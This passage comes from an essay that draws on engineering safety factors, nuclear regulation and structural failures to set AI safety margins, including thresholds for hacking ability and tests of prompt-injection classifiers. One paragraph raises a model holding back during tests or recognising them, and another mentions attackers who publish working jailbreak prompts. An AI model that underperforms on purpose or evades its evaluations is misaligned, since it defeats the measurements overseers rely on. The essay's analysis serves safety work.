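*A long record.* If the company has only ten earlier models from which to estimate the spread of 0.3, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55, and β anywhere from 2.4 down to 1.2. The company also has no accepted practice from which to take a target. The email company could use the losses its customers tolerated when human bookkeepers paid their invoices, but nobody has a comparable figure for catastrophes. Even if 100 frontier models had reached the market without a catastrophe, the rule of three would support an upper limit on the risk no lower than about 3% per model, and only if the next model were no more dangerous than the last.

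Traffic loads have been stable enough that when Nowak and Iatsko checked a calibration from the 1980s against modern traffic, they found about the same β. The company's figures might be out of date within a year. If better tools let the same model do 50% more six months after release, the load rises from 30 to 45 hours and β falls to 0.8, which means the chance of being over the threshold is about one in five.

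Suppose the task length a user can reach varies between attempts, with a median of 30 hours and a spread of 0.3. The best of 1,000 independent attempts would be about 80 hours, well over the threshold. Engineers face a similar effect with weather, and they design for the largest load they expect in 50 years. But nobody is looking for the storm that overloads a roof, and that storm doesn't make the next one worse. An attacker who searches for a prompt that works can publish it, and other people can use it against every copy of the model the same day.

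Unlike steel, a model might hold back during a test. If it did, the ratio of 1.5 could be far too low, and ratios from earlier models that didn't hold back would not reveal the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

### Does high-reliability engineering transfer to AI?

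Some AI researchers think their field should copy more than safety margins from engineering. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of otherwise clever people had made. He wanted developers to write hundreds of pages of specifications stating how an AI should behave in each kind of use and how much error is acceptable there.

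The safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says his colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, and had models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They compared those predictions with test measurements, rather than just recording a pass or a fail, so that a mismatch would reveal something the models had left out.

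Byrnes argues that nobody can do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody had specified.

One could instead specify only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that if the AGI follows the letter of the prohibitions, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to ensure that it follows either.

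Byrnes still thinks engineering standards are relevant. Nobody could test the solar instrument inside the sun's atmosphere, but it worked the first time because the engineers understood it well enough to predict its behaviour there. He thinks developers need to understand AGI in the same way, since the first system with a real chance to seize power irreversibly has to behave well without having been tested in that situation. He admits that he does not know how to reach that understanding, and suggests that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives more than its actions.

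Several readers thought he had chosen the wrong standard. One proposed aiming for high reliability in much narrower tasks, such as a single model call that resists certain attacks 99.99% of the time, just as cars benefit from reliable brakes even though brakes don't solve every traffic problem. Byrnes replied that this was like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Another reader suggested specifying only the outcomes to avoid and the states in which they could happen. For instance, if lightning would destroy a device, engineers should keep it indoors during thunderstorms.

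The two sides mostly have different systems in mind. Ordinary engineering suits systems as easy to specify as the email company's payment code. For an agent that can take on any task in any company, Byrnes has the stronger case. A margin allows for more of a known load, such as deeper snow or longer hacking tasks. It does not help much if the system fails in a way the tests never measured. For example, doubling the margin on the hacking score would not stop a model from persuading an employee to give it a password.

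Calibration and Byrnes's approach also have different requirements. Code committees had decades of buildings, so they could calibrate without knowing why the old factors worked. The engineers of the solar instrument had no earlier flights into the sun's atmosphere, but they had models they could trust. Developers of frontier AI have neither a long record nor trustworthy models, which is a reason to limit what a system can do while they collect evidence.

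### What AI rules require

The most explicit legal text on AI margins is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5–15 companies would have the duties the chapter covers.

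Companies that sign the Code must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin appropriate to that risk. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment;
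- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, or a poor record of similar assessments;
- safeguards that people get around or switch off.

The Code sets no formula, minimum or target (such as β = 3.0) for the margin. Companies may also express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", which can't be multiplied by a numerical factor such as 1.6. They must still describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If the office compares these reports over several years, it may learn what margins companies actually use, which is the same kind of information structural engineers started from.

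The Code's testing rules also affect the margin. They require companies to use methods that bring out as much of a model's ability as likely misusers could. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with company practice. It notes that some hacking tests had flexible limits on how much text the model could produce, and that some weapons-related tests reported whether the model succeeded within five attempts. Such choices can change a score a great deal. For example, a model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A margin therefore means little unless the company also states how it tested.

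Company frameworks are no more precise. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, offers developers a template that draws on the Code and California's frontier AI law, and the template also requires "appropriate safety margins". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches certain thresholds. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has reached one. It expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on known weapons, but offers no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt. Its thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research have no numerical margin. It suggests that earlier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible for automated research, and these would act as a margin.

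Anthropic also states the main claims of its risk report in words, for example calling strong covert capabilities "unlikely" and some kinds of hidden misalignment "very unlikely". Such wording is honest when data are scarce, but it makes a margin hard to check. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each of them "unlikely". The risk is one in 125 if "unlikely" means 20%, but one in 8,000 if it means 5%.

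A company could already be more specific by giving each of the Code's three uncertainties its own factor, as structural engineers do with loads and strengths. In the hacking example, suppose it borrows a β of 3.0 for want of anything better. With the same spreads, the threshold must then be 2.95 times the expected ability (e raised to the power 3 × 0.36). The expected ability is 1.5 times the test score because the tests miss some of it, and another 1.5 times because the model may improve before the next test. Altogether,

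2.95 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 6.6,

so the company should act once a model scores 60/6.6, or about 9 hours. The model that scored 20 passed that point long ago. The third uncertainty belongs on the strength side. If a successful attack on the safeguards would halve the threshold to 30 hours, the company should act at 4.5 hours.

A reviewer can challenge each of these numbers separately, especially β = 3.0, which comes from office floors and snowy roofs. That isn't possible when a company writes only that its margin is appropriate. The company can also calculate how much better information would help. If it tested twice as often, the factor for improvement between tests would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2, and it could wait until a model scored 11 hours instead of 9, not counting any allowance for broken safeguards.

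## Accepting an unproven or less conservative method

Large safety margins cost money and reduce performance, so engineers often ask to use smaller ones or to replace a cautious calculation method with a more accurate one. The committees and regulators who write codes have often agreed, usually on condition that the engineer supplies extra analysis or tests. The older methods were conservative but not certifiable. An AI developer who gives up a certified rule for a heuristic still takes a similar step, because they lose protection that did not depend on predicting exactly how the system would behave.

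### More analysis for a smaller factor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers and other pressure vessels, which are closed containers that hold gas or liquid under pressure. Under its standard rules, a designer calculated only the main stress in the wall, which comes from the pressure pushing the wall outward. Higher stresses arise at notches and corners, and where one part is hotter than another. The code allowed for these with a large safety factor and with rules about shape, such as a minimum radius for the curved edge of a vessel's end.

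In 1968 ASME added alternative rules that allow a higher main stress if the designer analyses local stresses in detail. The criteria document, ASME (1969), explains that this analysis could replace a larger safety factor that "really reflected lack of knowledge".

| | Standard rules | Alternative rules |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of yield stress | 5/8 (a factor of 1.6) | 2/3 (a factor of 1.5) |
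| Highest share of breaking strength | 1/4 (a factor of 4) | 1/3 (a factor of 3) |
| Stresses the designer must analyse | main stress in the wall | main, bending, thermal and local stresses, and the effect of repeated loads |

The lower of the two limits applies. For a steel that yields at 40,000 pounds per square inch and breaks at 80,000, the standard rules allow a stress of 20,000 and the alternative rules allow 26,667. A thicker wall lowers the stress, so a vessel that needs a two-inch wall under the standard rules needs only about an inch and a half under the alternative rules.

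In return, the designer has to sort the stresses into categories with different limits. For this steel, the main stress from pressure may not exceed 26,667, because if the whole wall yields, the pressure keeps stretching it. The limit for the main stress plus the bending stress is 40,000. When the stresses from hot and cold parts pushing against each other are added to these, the limit is 80,000, twice the stress at which the steel yields.

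There is a good reason for that last limit, even though it looks reckless. Suppose heating stretches a strip of metal to twice the strain at which it yields. The strip deforms permanently, so when the vessel cools, the surrounding metal squeezes the strip into compression. The next heating has to undo this compression before it can put the strip in tension. From then on, the strip moves between full compression and full tension without any more permanent deformation. Above twice the yield stress, every cycle would permanently deform it again.

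The designer also has to check for fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, which the standard rules did not treat as a separate way of failing. Suppose a plant fills and empties one vessel every week and another every two hours. Over 20 years, that is about 1,000 cycles for the first and 88,000 for the second, but the standard thickness formula would give both the same wall thickness. Under the alternative rules, the designer calculates the stress at each notch and checks how many cycles the metal can survive there. The extra analysis can justify a thinner wall, but it can also show that a vessel needs a better design.

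Designers often can't tell which category a stress belongs in, and the choice can triple the limit. ASME's committee therefore published a table that settles most cases, so that designers would rely on the committee's judgement instead of their own. AI developers who want different limits for different kinds of failure need a similar table written by someone else, because otherwise they may put an awkward failure in the category with the most generous limit. The committee left out metal hot enough to creep (stretch slowly under a steady load), because research on repeated loads at those temperatures was still going on.

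A frontier developer could make the same kind of trade. In the hacking example, the company allowed a factor of 1.5 for ability that its tests missed. If it learned how users had got more out of earlier models and used those techniques in its own tests, it might justify a factor of 1.1. It could then wait to act until a model scored about 12 hours instead of 9.

### Realistic calculations of reactor accidents

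The fuel in a nuclear reactor sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, with water flowing past them. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, but the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. An emergency system then has to flood the core before the tubes get too hot. The tubes are mostly zirconium, which reacts with steam when it is very hot, and the heat this gives off speeds up the reaction. Since 1974, US regulations have required operators to show by calculation that the tubes would not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) in such an accident.

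At first, operators had to use conservative models that followed Appendix K of the regulations and assumed, for example, that the reaction between metal and steam never runs short of steam. Years of experiments then showed that the tubes would stay much cooler than these models predicted. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed operators to use realistic models instead, and explained why in the Federal Register (1988), the US government's official journal.

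The old calculations forced some reactors to run below the power they could safely reach, which made electricity more expensive. They could also lead to worse emergency systems and operating procedures. For instance, limits on the power in each part of the core made it harder to arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons struck the reactor vessel. Neutrons make the vessel's steel brittle and so more likely to crack if cold water suddenly floods the vessel. The NRC staff added in *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) that the old rules had diverted engineers from real safety questions to calculations based on assumptions known to be physically wrong.

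The NRC also weighed the savings, estimating that a plant that raised its power by 5% would save between $18 million and $127 million over time. It admitted that the effect on safety would differ from plant to plant, since some operators might install less emergency equipment. But it considered a large pipe break so unlikely that the choice of model would hardly change the risk to the public.

The NRC left the limit at 2,200 °F and changed only how operators could show that they met it. An operator with a realistic model has to compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability" that the temperature would stay within the limit. The NRC accepts a probability of 95%. It expected the review of each new type of model to take about one person-year of staff time.

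The staff also asked for models that predict the average of the experimental data instead of an upper bound on it. If modellers leave something out, they should count it as part of the uncertainty instead of adding a few undisclosed degrees to be safe. When 20 parts of a calculation each contain a small hidden safety margin, nobody can tell how large the total margin is. AI developers can likewise report a best estimate of a failure rate separately from its uncertainty.

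### The 59-run rule

The NRC did not prescribe a way to find the 95th percentile. A common method is to run the model 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and to keep the highest temperature. Each run has a 95% chance of coming out below the 95th percentile. The chance that all 59 do so is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The highest run is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with a probability of just over 95%. With 58 runs, the probability would be just under 95%. The arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three and holds for any number of uncertain inputs.

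One 95% is a share of accidents, and the other is how often the procedure gives a high enough answer. If 100 operators each did 59 runs, about five would get a highest temperature that was too low. *Proposed Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in 10 CFR 50.46* (1988), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of independent experts that advises the NRC, supported the new rule. But one member, Harold Lewis, complained in the letter that the NRC's own work on uncertainty was similarly muddled, because it confused uncertainty with a probability distribution and misused the term "confidence limits". He wanted professional statisticians to help.

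With so few runs, an operator will usually overestimate the 95th percentile. Suppose the temperatures are normally distributed with a mean of 1,800 °F and a standard deviation of 150 °F. The true 95th percentile is about 2,047 °F, but the highest of 59 runs will be about 2,150 °F on average. There is also a one in five chance that at least one run goes over 2,200 °F, even though the reactor meets the requirement.

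The operator has to fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them, because repeating the set of 59 makes a misleading result more likely. Suppose a reactor would exceed the limit in 5% of accidents. A single set has about a 5% chance of containing no run above the limit, but if the operator does ten sets, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them contains none. An operator who plans 93 runs can use the second-highest temperature with the same confidence, which reduces the average penalty by about 30 degrees.

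AI developers should check how often the dangerous situation arises before adopting the 95% figure. The NRC applied it to a very rare accident. If one hidden instruction reaches the email company's agent every day, a defence that works 95% of the time lets about 18 through each year.

### Errors in either direction

All 59 runs use the same equations, so they can't reveal an error in those equations. The NRC therefore made operators report such errors when they found them. Operators have 30 days to report an error or change that moves the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F, and they must report smaller ones once a year. They also have to add up the sizes of successive changes without letting increases and decreases cancel. If one correction raises the temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the total is 70 °F, and the operator must report it within 30 days.

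Some commenters wanted to report only errors that had made a reactor look safer than it was, or to raise the threshold to 100 °F. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. It conceded that the 50 °F threshold was largely a matter of judgement. Similarly, an update that unexpectedly makes a classifier catch far more attacks benefits customers, but it also means that the developers do not understand the classifier as well as they thought.

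The NRC already knew that the conservative method contained one error in the unsafe direction. Appendix K had listed an equation by Dougall and Rohsenow as acceptable for calculating how fast the tubes lose heat, but later research showed that it sometimes overestimates the cooling. The NRC banned the equation from new models where it gives unsafe results, but let operators keep it in approved models because the other assumptions more than made up for the error. This permission ends once changes to a model lower its calculated temperature by 50 °F or more.

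A method can thus be conservative overall while one of its parts is not, and this becomes dangerous when somebody reduces the overall margin. Suppose the email company knows that its classifier misses many attacks written in Polish, but the company limits payments to strangers to £50 a day. It might reasonably tolerate the weakness at that limit, but it should fix the weakness before raising the limit to £5,000.

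### Objections to the 1988 rule

One commenter argued that the rule was illegal because it served only to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty, so it is right to reduce them when uncertainty falls. It added that keeping an unnecessary margin uses up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. This is a good answer if operators spend some of the savings on safety, but the rule did not require them to.

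The same commenter objected that researchers had not finished the full-scale tests of the emergency cooling. The NRC answered that operators had to allow for the remaining uncertainty, and that the one full-scale test so far had shown more margin than expected from the small-scale tests. The NRC's own method for estimating uncertainty was also unfinished. The ACRS and a second group of reviewers were generally favourable, but both noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the method for every phase of a large accident, and some reviewers doubted that anyone could. The NRC went ahead because it was confident that its staff would finish the work before they needed it.

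An anonymous person in the industry wrote that the rule was unsound, and that public comment was not a fair hearing because expert insiders would be afraid to speak. The NRC dismissed this for lack of detail. Of the 21 general comments, 19 came from supporters in the nuclear industry. That could mean the rule was sound, but we would also expect it if insiders who thought the rule unsound were afraid to say so. A regulator who asks an AI company's staff whether a heuristic is safe would have the same problem, unless the staff could answer without their employer finding out.

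In 2009 Mark Leyse objected to the limit itself and petitioned the NRC to replace the figure of 2,200 °F. He argued that in some experiments the reaction between metal and steam had run out of control at lower temperatures, and that both the conservative and the realistic models underestimated how fast it goes. The NRC rejected his petitions in January 2021, explaining in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* (2021) that he had not supplied enough new information. Both methods rely on the same limit. If it were too high, an operator would gain nothing by going back to the conservative method, unless its extra margin were large enough to make up for the error.

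The NRC also let operators keep using the old method indefinitely, as 17 of the 21 commenters on this question had recommended. It considered both methods safe, and operators who did not need more power would have gained nothing from a costly new analysis. The current regulation, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, still allowed both methods in July 2026.

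### Approving a process instead of each method

Reactor operators generally need the NRC's approval before they adopt a new method for a safety analysis. They don't need it if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the method for that purpose. In July 2026 the NRC proposed another exception, which would let an operator change a method without asking if the NRC had approved the operator's programme for checking it. The programme would have to show that the software works as intended, that its predictions match reality, and how uncertain those predictions are.

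An AI developer who updates a model every month would find this attractive, because no regulator could review each version from scratch. But the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* rules out a single programme for everything. Methods differ too much, so the NRC would approve a separate process for each one. By the same logic, approval of a company's tests for prompt injection would not extend to its tests for hacking ability.

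The NRC expects the change to help new kinds of reactor most, because they lack decades of data and their operators will want to revise their methods as data come in. The proposal is also riskiest for these reactors, because a programme that checks predictions against measurements can't do much until there are measurements. For a new reactor or a new kind of AI model, the regulator should therefore keep reviewing each change until the programme has made some correct predictions.

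The NRC is also changing its independent review. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the ACRS will concentrate on safety-significant issues, especially those with "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. A similar rule for AI would save reviewers' time, but someone other than the developer would have to decide what is novel, because a developer in a hurry has an incentive to call its new model a routine update.

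### Fewer tests, larger penalty

Structural engineers sometimes rely on tests because they have no trusted formula for a new component. Annex D of BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the European rules for structural design, explains how to turn test results into a strength that a designer may use. The engineer starts from the average of the tests and subtracts a multiple of their spread:

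characteristic strength = average − k × spread.

The aim is a strength that 95% of such components would exceed. With few tests, the engineer knows neither the average nor the spread very well, so k is larger. The table gives the standard statistical values of k for normally distributed strengths and applies them to tests with an average of 100 and a spread of 10. The designer must then divide the result by another safety factor. The last column uses an invented value of 1.25 for this factor.

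| Number of tests | k | Characteristic strength | Design strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 66 | 53 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 81 | 65 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 84 | 67 |

An engineer who does ten tests instead of three can use 22% more strength from the same component, but unlimited tests would add only about 3% more. If the engineer already knows the spread in strength from similar components, k for three tests falls from 3.37 to 1.90, which is as good as doing seven more tests.

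The same penalty would suit AI tests. Suppose three teams of testers need 100 hours on average to get past the email company's classifier, with a spread of 40. The formula then gives 100 − 3.37 × 40 = −35 hours, an impossible result, because it assumes a normal distribution, which poorly describes times that vary so much. If the company uses the logarithms of the times, it gets about 25 hours. With ten teams and the same average and spread, it gets about 44. If the company advertised "100 hours to defeat" based on three teams, it would be claiming four times what the data support.

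Annex D also sets conditions for the tests. The engineer has to agree a plan with the testing organisation beforehand, including a prediction of the results and the ways the component might fail. The samples have to represent the real product. If the results differ significantly from the prediction, the engineer must look for an explanation. The results are valid only for the conditions of the tests, unless theory or earlier tests support a wider claim. BSI has since published a newer edition, *BS EN 1990-1* (2026).

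Few AI developers publish a prediction before they test a safeguard, although doing so would take almost no effort. If they expected a classifier to miss 2% of attacks and it misses only 0.1%, the test set may be too easy.

### Methods that no rule covers

Many codes allow alternatives because no code can cover every good idea. Building officials can usually approve a material or method that the code doesn't mention if it is at least as safe as what the code prescribes. The NRC can approve an alternative to the engineering standards in its regulations if the operator shows either that the alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that the normal requirement would cause hardship without a compensating gain in quality and safety.

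The hardship test is easier to abuse because it lets an operator do less without substituting anything equally good, but it does have sensible uses. If the email company had to phone a customer before every payment to a new recipient, even one of £2, the calls might cost far more than the thefts they prevented. The company should then have to prove that the benefit is small, not just that the calls are annoying.

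Aviation authorities write *special conditions*, extra requirements for a particular aircraft, when its manufacturer uses technology that the existing rules don't cover well. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) describes the ones the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. If one cell overheats, it can heat its neighbours until the whole battery burns. One of the FAA's nine requirements was that the design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

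Boeing calculated that a battery cell on its 787 would vent, or release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later another battery failed during a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). The observed rate was nearly 400 times the calculated one, and if Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more such failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

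The manufacturer based its failure rate for the cells on about 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design, according to a passage of the investigators' report quoted in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*. It tested a battery that differed from the final design, and did not test under the most severe conditions possible in service. Boeing's analysis did not consider that a short circuit inside one cell could set off all the others, as happened at Boston.

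Boeing and the FAA had also read the requirement narrowly. According to the NTSB, they testified that they had considered only failures in which a cell vented with smoke and fire, although the requirement covered any uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. In their statement of probable cause, quoted by FlightGlobal, the investigators blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing. Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner* reports that the investigators also criticised the FAA for not requiring a test in which a battery overheats in this way.

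The requirement was a good specification, since a battery that met it would not have burned, but the evidence that the battery met it was poor. A more useful test would have made one cell fail on purpose to see what happened to the rest. Boeing's redesign included a steel enclosure around the battery and a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft, to protect passengers even if the cells failed again.

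### Terms for an AI developer

Suppose the email company wants to replace its payment rule with the classifier, and it needs the consent of the insurer that covers its customers' losses. The insurer could take its terms from these codes:

- *The limit stays the same.* If the company had promised that fraud would cost customers less than £10,000 a month, it can't raise that figure because it is changing the method.
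- *The company analyses what the old rule covered without analysis.* The payment rule stopped every payment to a stranger, whatever the trick. The company now has to list the tricks, such as fake invoices, altered bank details and instructions hidden in images, and test the classifier against each. The insurer decides how serious each kind of failure is.
- *The company claims only what its tests support at the pessimistic end.* It fixes the number of trials in advance and reports them all. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 random trials without a failure to claim that fewer than 1% of attacks of a given kind get through.
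- *Testers attack the exact version that customers will use.* They use adaptive attacks, and they also switch the classifier off and measure how much a thief could then steal.
- *The insurer runs its own tests.* It hires different testers and lets them choose their own methods, so that a mistake in the company's tests does not reappear in the review.
- *The company reports surprises in both directions.* The insurer might set a threshold of half a percentage point. If an update cuts the share of missed attacks by 0.4 points in English and raises it by 0.3 points in Polish, the total is 0.7 and the company must report it.
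- *The payment rule remains available.* Cautious customers can keep it, and the company tests the switch back to it regularly, so that it can protect everyone within minutes if the classifier fails.
- *Permission covers only the conditions of the tests.* If the company starts to handle payroll as well as invoices, it has to apply again.

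## Changing margins after failures and new evidence

Suppose the insurer accepts the classifier, and a year later a thief succeeds with a trick that nobody tested. The insurer must then decide whether to change the limit, the tests or the method. Committees that write engineering codes have faced this decision many times, including in Los Angeles in 1994 over a steel joint that the building code favoured.

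### The Northridge earthquake

A steel *moment frame* resists sideways forces through stiff joints between its beams and columns, without solid walls or diagonal braces. Engineers expect the beams to bend permanently near the joints in a strong earthquake, which absorbs energy. Because engineers trusted this behaviour, building codes let them design such frames with a fraction of the strength needed to survive the earthquake undamaged. If a joint snaps before the beam bends, the lower strength is no longer justified.

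From the 1970s, the usual beam-to-column joint in California steel frames was welded at the top and bottom of the beam and bolted in the middle. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Earthquake-Resisting System that Surprised the Profession* traces its acceptance to tests published in 1972. By 1988 the Uniform Building Code required this joint in earthquake-resisting steel frames unless the engineer proved that another would work, and the alternative had to withstand forces 25% higher.

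The tests did not justify that much confidence.

| Published | Depth of beams tested | Result | Researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 18 and 24 inches | four of five joints with bolted middles broke abruptly, after a good deal of bending | excellent overall |
| 1985 | 18 inches, for a tower with 36-inch beams | six of eight joints broke in a brittle way | design verified |
| 1988 | 18 and 21 inches | only four of eight typical joints bent by more than 0.01 radians | broken welds "particularly dangerous" |
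| 1993 | 21 and 24 inches | only one of eight joints bent as far as a severe earthquake might require | practice needs careful review |

The last of these papers appeared one month before the earthquake. None of the test programmes had used a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot.

Meanwhile, construction had changed, although the joint was still the same on paper. To save labour, designers replaced many small joints with a few large ones, using beams up to 36 inches deep that could weigh 300 pounds per foot. Builders adopted a faster welding wire with no specified resistance to cracking. Steel mills began to supply beams stronger than specified, which made the weld more likely to fail before the beam.

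The earthquake struck on 17 January 1994, and ceilings and fireproofing hid most of the damage. STRUCTURE magazine describes how workers noticed cracks in the exposed joints of the unfinished Getty museum, and an engineer opened a ceiling in Santa Clarita City Hall and a broken bolt fell on his head. No welded moment frame collapsed, and the broken joints killed nobody.

It took years to establish how many buildings were damaged. STRUCTURE magazine reports visible fractures in more than 20 buildings and flaws detected by ultrasound in well over 100. Most of those flaws turned out to be welding defects that predated the earthquake, and they made up about two-thirds of the damage first reported. Some people also mistook a list of buildings awaiting inspection for a list of damaged ones. Researchers later checked the records of 155 properly inspected buildings, leaving out the old defects, and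 found at least one fractured joint in 90 of them. In 24 of those 90, more than a fifth of the inspected joints had fractured.

Builders kept using the joint that spring because building departments had neither the authority nor the data to stop them. Los Angeles County suspended its approval on 25 July, and the city followed on 1 August. On 14 September, just under eight months after the earthquake, the publisher of the Uniform Building Code removed the joint through an emergency change. After that, engineers had to show by testing that their joints would work.

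Modern Steel Construction (2016) describes the system that grew out of this change. In the most demanding class of frame, a joint must keep most of its strength while a machine pushes it back and forth far enough that the storey would lean 0.04 radians each way, or about six inches in a storey 13 feet high. A panel of experts can then *prequalify* the joint, which lets other engineers use it without new tests. The panel always requires large-scale tests, and strict rules limit how far anyone may apply the results to larger beams. The first list, in 2005, had two joints, and the 2016 list had nine, according to ENR's *AISC Standard Update Includes Nine Prequalified Steel Moment Connections*.

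One of the nine joints has a steel link that bends instead of the beam, although the rules then assumed that the beam would bend. The panel asked for two extra studies comparing whole frames that used the new joint with frames that used an accepted one. The frames performed about equally well, so the panel listed the joint. The rules now permit others like it if tests and analysis show equivalent performance.

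Early versions of the new rules called for only two or three matching tests. A joint that fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing three tests in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Two or three tests can expose a bad design, but they can't show that a joint's failure rate is low, so the panel also has to understand why the joint works.

A method approved by an industry standard can be an under-tested heuristic. Suppose a standard approves a filter against prompt injection after tests on agents with five tools, and developers then install it on agents with 50 tools and access to the payroll. A reviewer should ask for the tests behind the approval and compare the largest system tested with the one in use. The standards body should state the largest system tested in the standard, and it should not require more evidence for other filters than it has for the one it approved.

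### Two failures the rules had left out

Researchers had at least tested the Northridge joint for the kind of failure it later suffered. In two earlier British disasters, the rules did not cover the kind of failure that occurred.

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in east London, assembled from factory-made concrete panels. The by-laws covered the loads that its walls and floors would normally carry, but not the loss of a wall. Building (1968) reported that the parties at the inquiry agreed there was no code of practice for such buildings. On 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor ignited leaking gas when she lit a match to make tea. The explosion blew out part of a load-bearing wall, and the corner of the building collapsed above and below her flat. Pearson and Delatte (2005), in *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes*, report that four people died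 at once and 17 were injured, one of whom died later.

The housing minister told the House of Commons that the local council had certified the building as meeting the by-laws, and that the inquiry blamed the design and not the workmanship (Hansard, 1968). Pearson and Delatte consider both the design and the workmanship deeply flawed. The minister also admitted that neither the designers nor his own ministry had recognised the danger. Stronger panels would have helped little, because the building lacked ties between panels and had no other way to carry the load once a panel was gone.

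The government first advised councils to cut off the gas in about 50 blocks that seemed at risk. New regulations followed in April 1970 for buildings of more than five storeys. As MPs described them in Hansard (1970), any part of the structure whose loss would damage more than 750 square feet of floor or more than three storeys must withstand an extra 720 pounds per square foot.

Austen Albu, who led the opposition to the regulations, said the required load was more than 20 times the normal load in a home. He put the cost at £18–20 million and argued that the health service could save far more lives with the money. Nicholas Ridley, a civil engineer, said civil servants had plucked the load figure out of the air. Renée Short traced it to Ronan Point and some later design studies. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government*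 (1969) gave the profession's view that the ministry had taken the evidence about gas explosions too literally.

The critics had a good case against the 720 pounds, which rested on very little experience. The limit on damage is easier to defend because it applies whatever destroys the wall, whether gas, fire or a lorry. Similarly, a developer who can't estimate how often a classifier will fail can limit how much the agent may lose when the classifier fails.

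The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. British rules required its cabin to withstand twice the working pressure, and the manufacturer, de Havilland, designed it for two and a half times. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,057 flights because a fatigue crack had grown from the corner of a window. A thicker skin would have delayed the crack, but the pressure rule gave no way to predict for how many flights.

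De Havilland had tested part of a cabin for fatigue, and it lasted 18,000 cycles. But the company had already tested the same part at twice the working pressure. That overload stretched the metal at the window corners and left it in compression, which slows the growth of cracks. The tested part was therefore better protected than the cabins in service. After the disasters, repeated-pressure tests of complete cabins became standard. From 1956, US rules also let manufacturers show instead that the aircraft would survive the failure of one main part.

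AI developers repeat de Havilland's mistake when they test a classifier with the same attacks they trained it on.

### Lowering a factor

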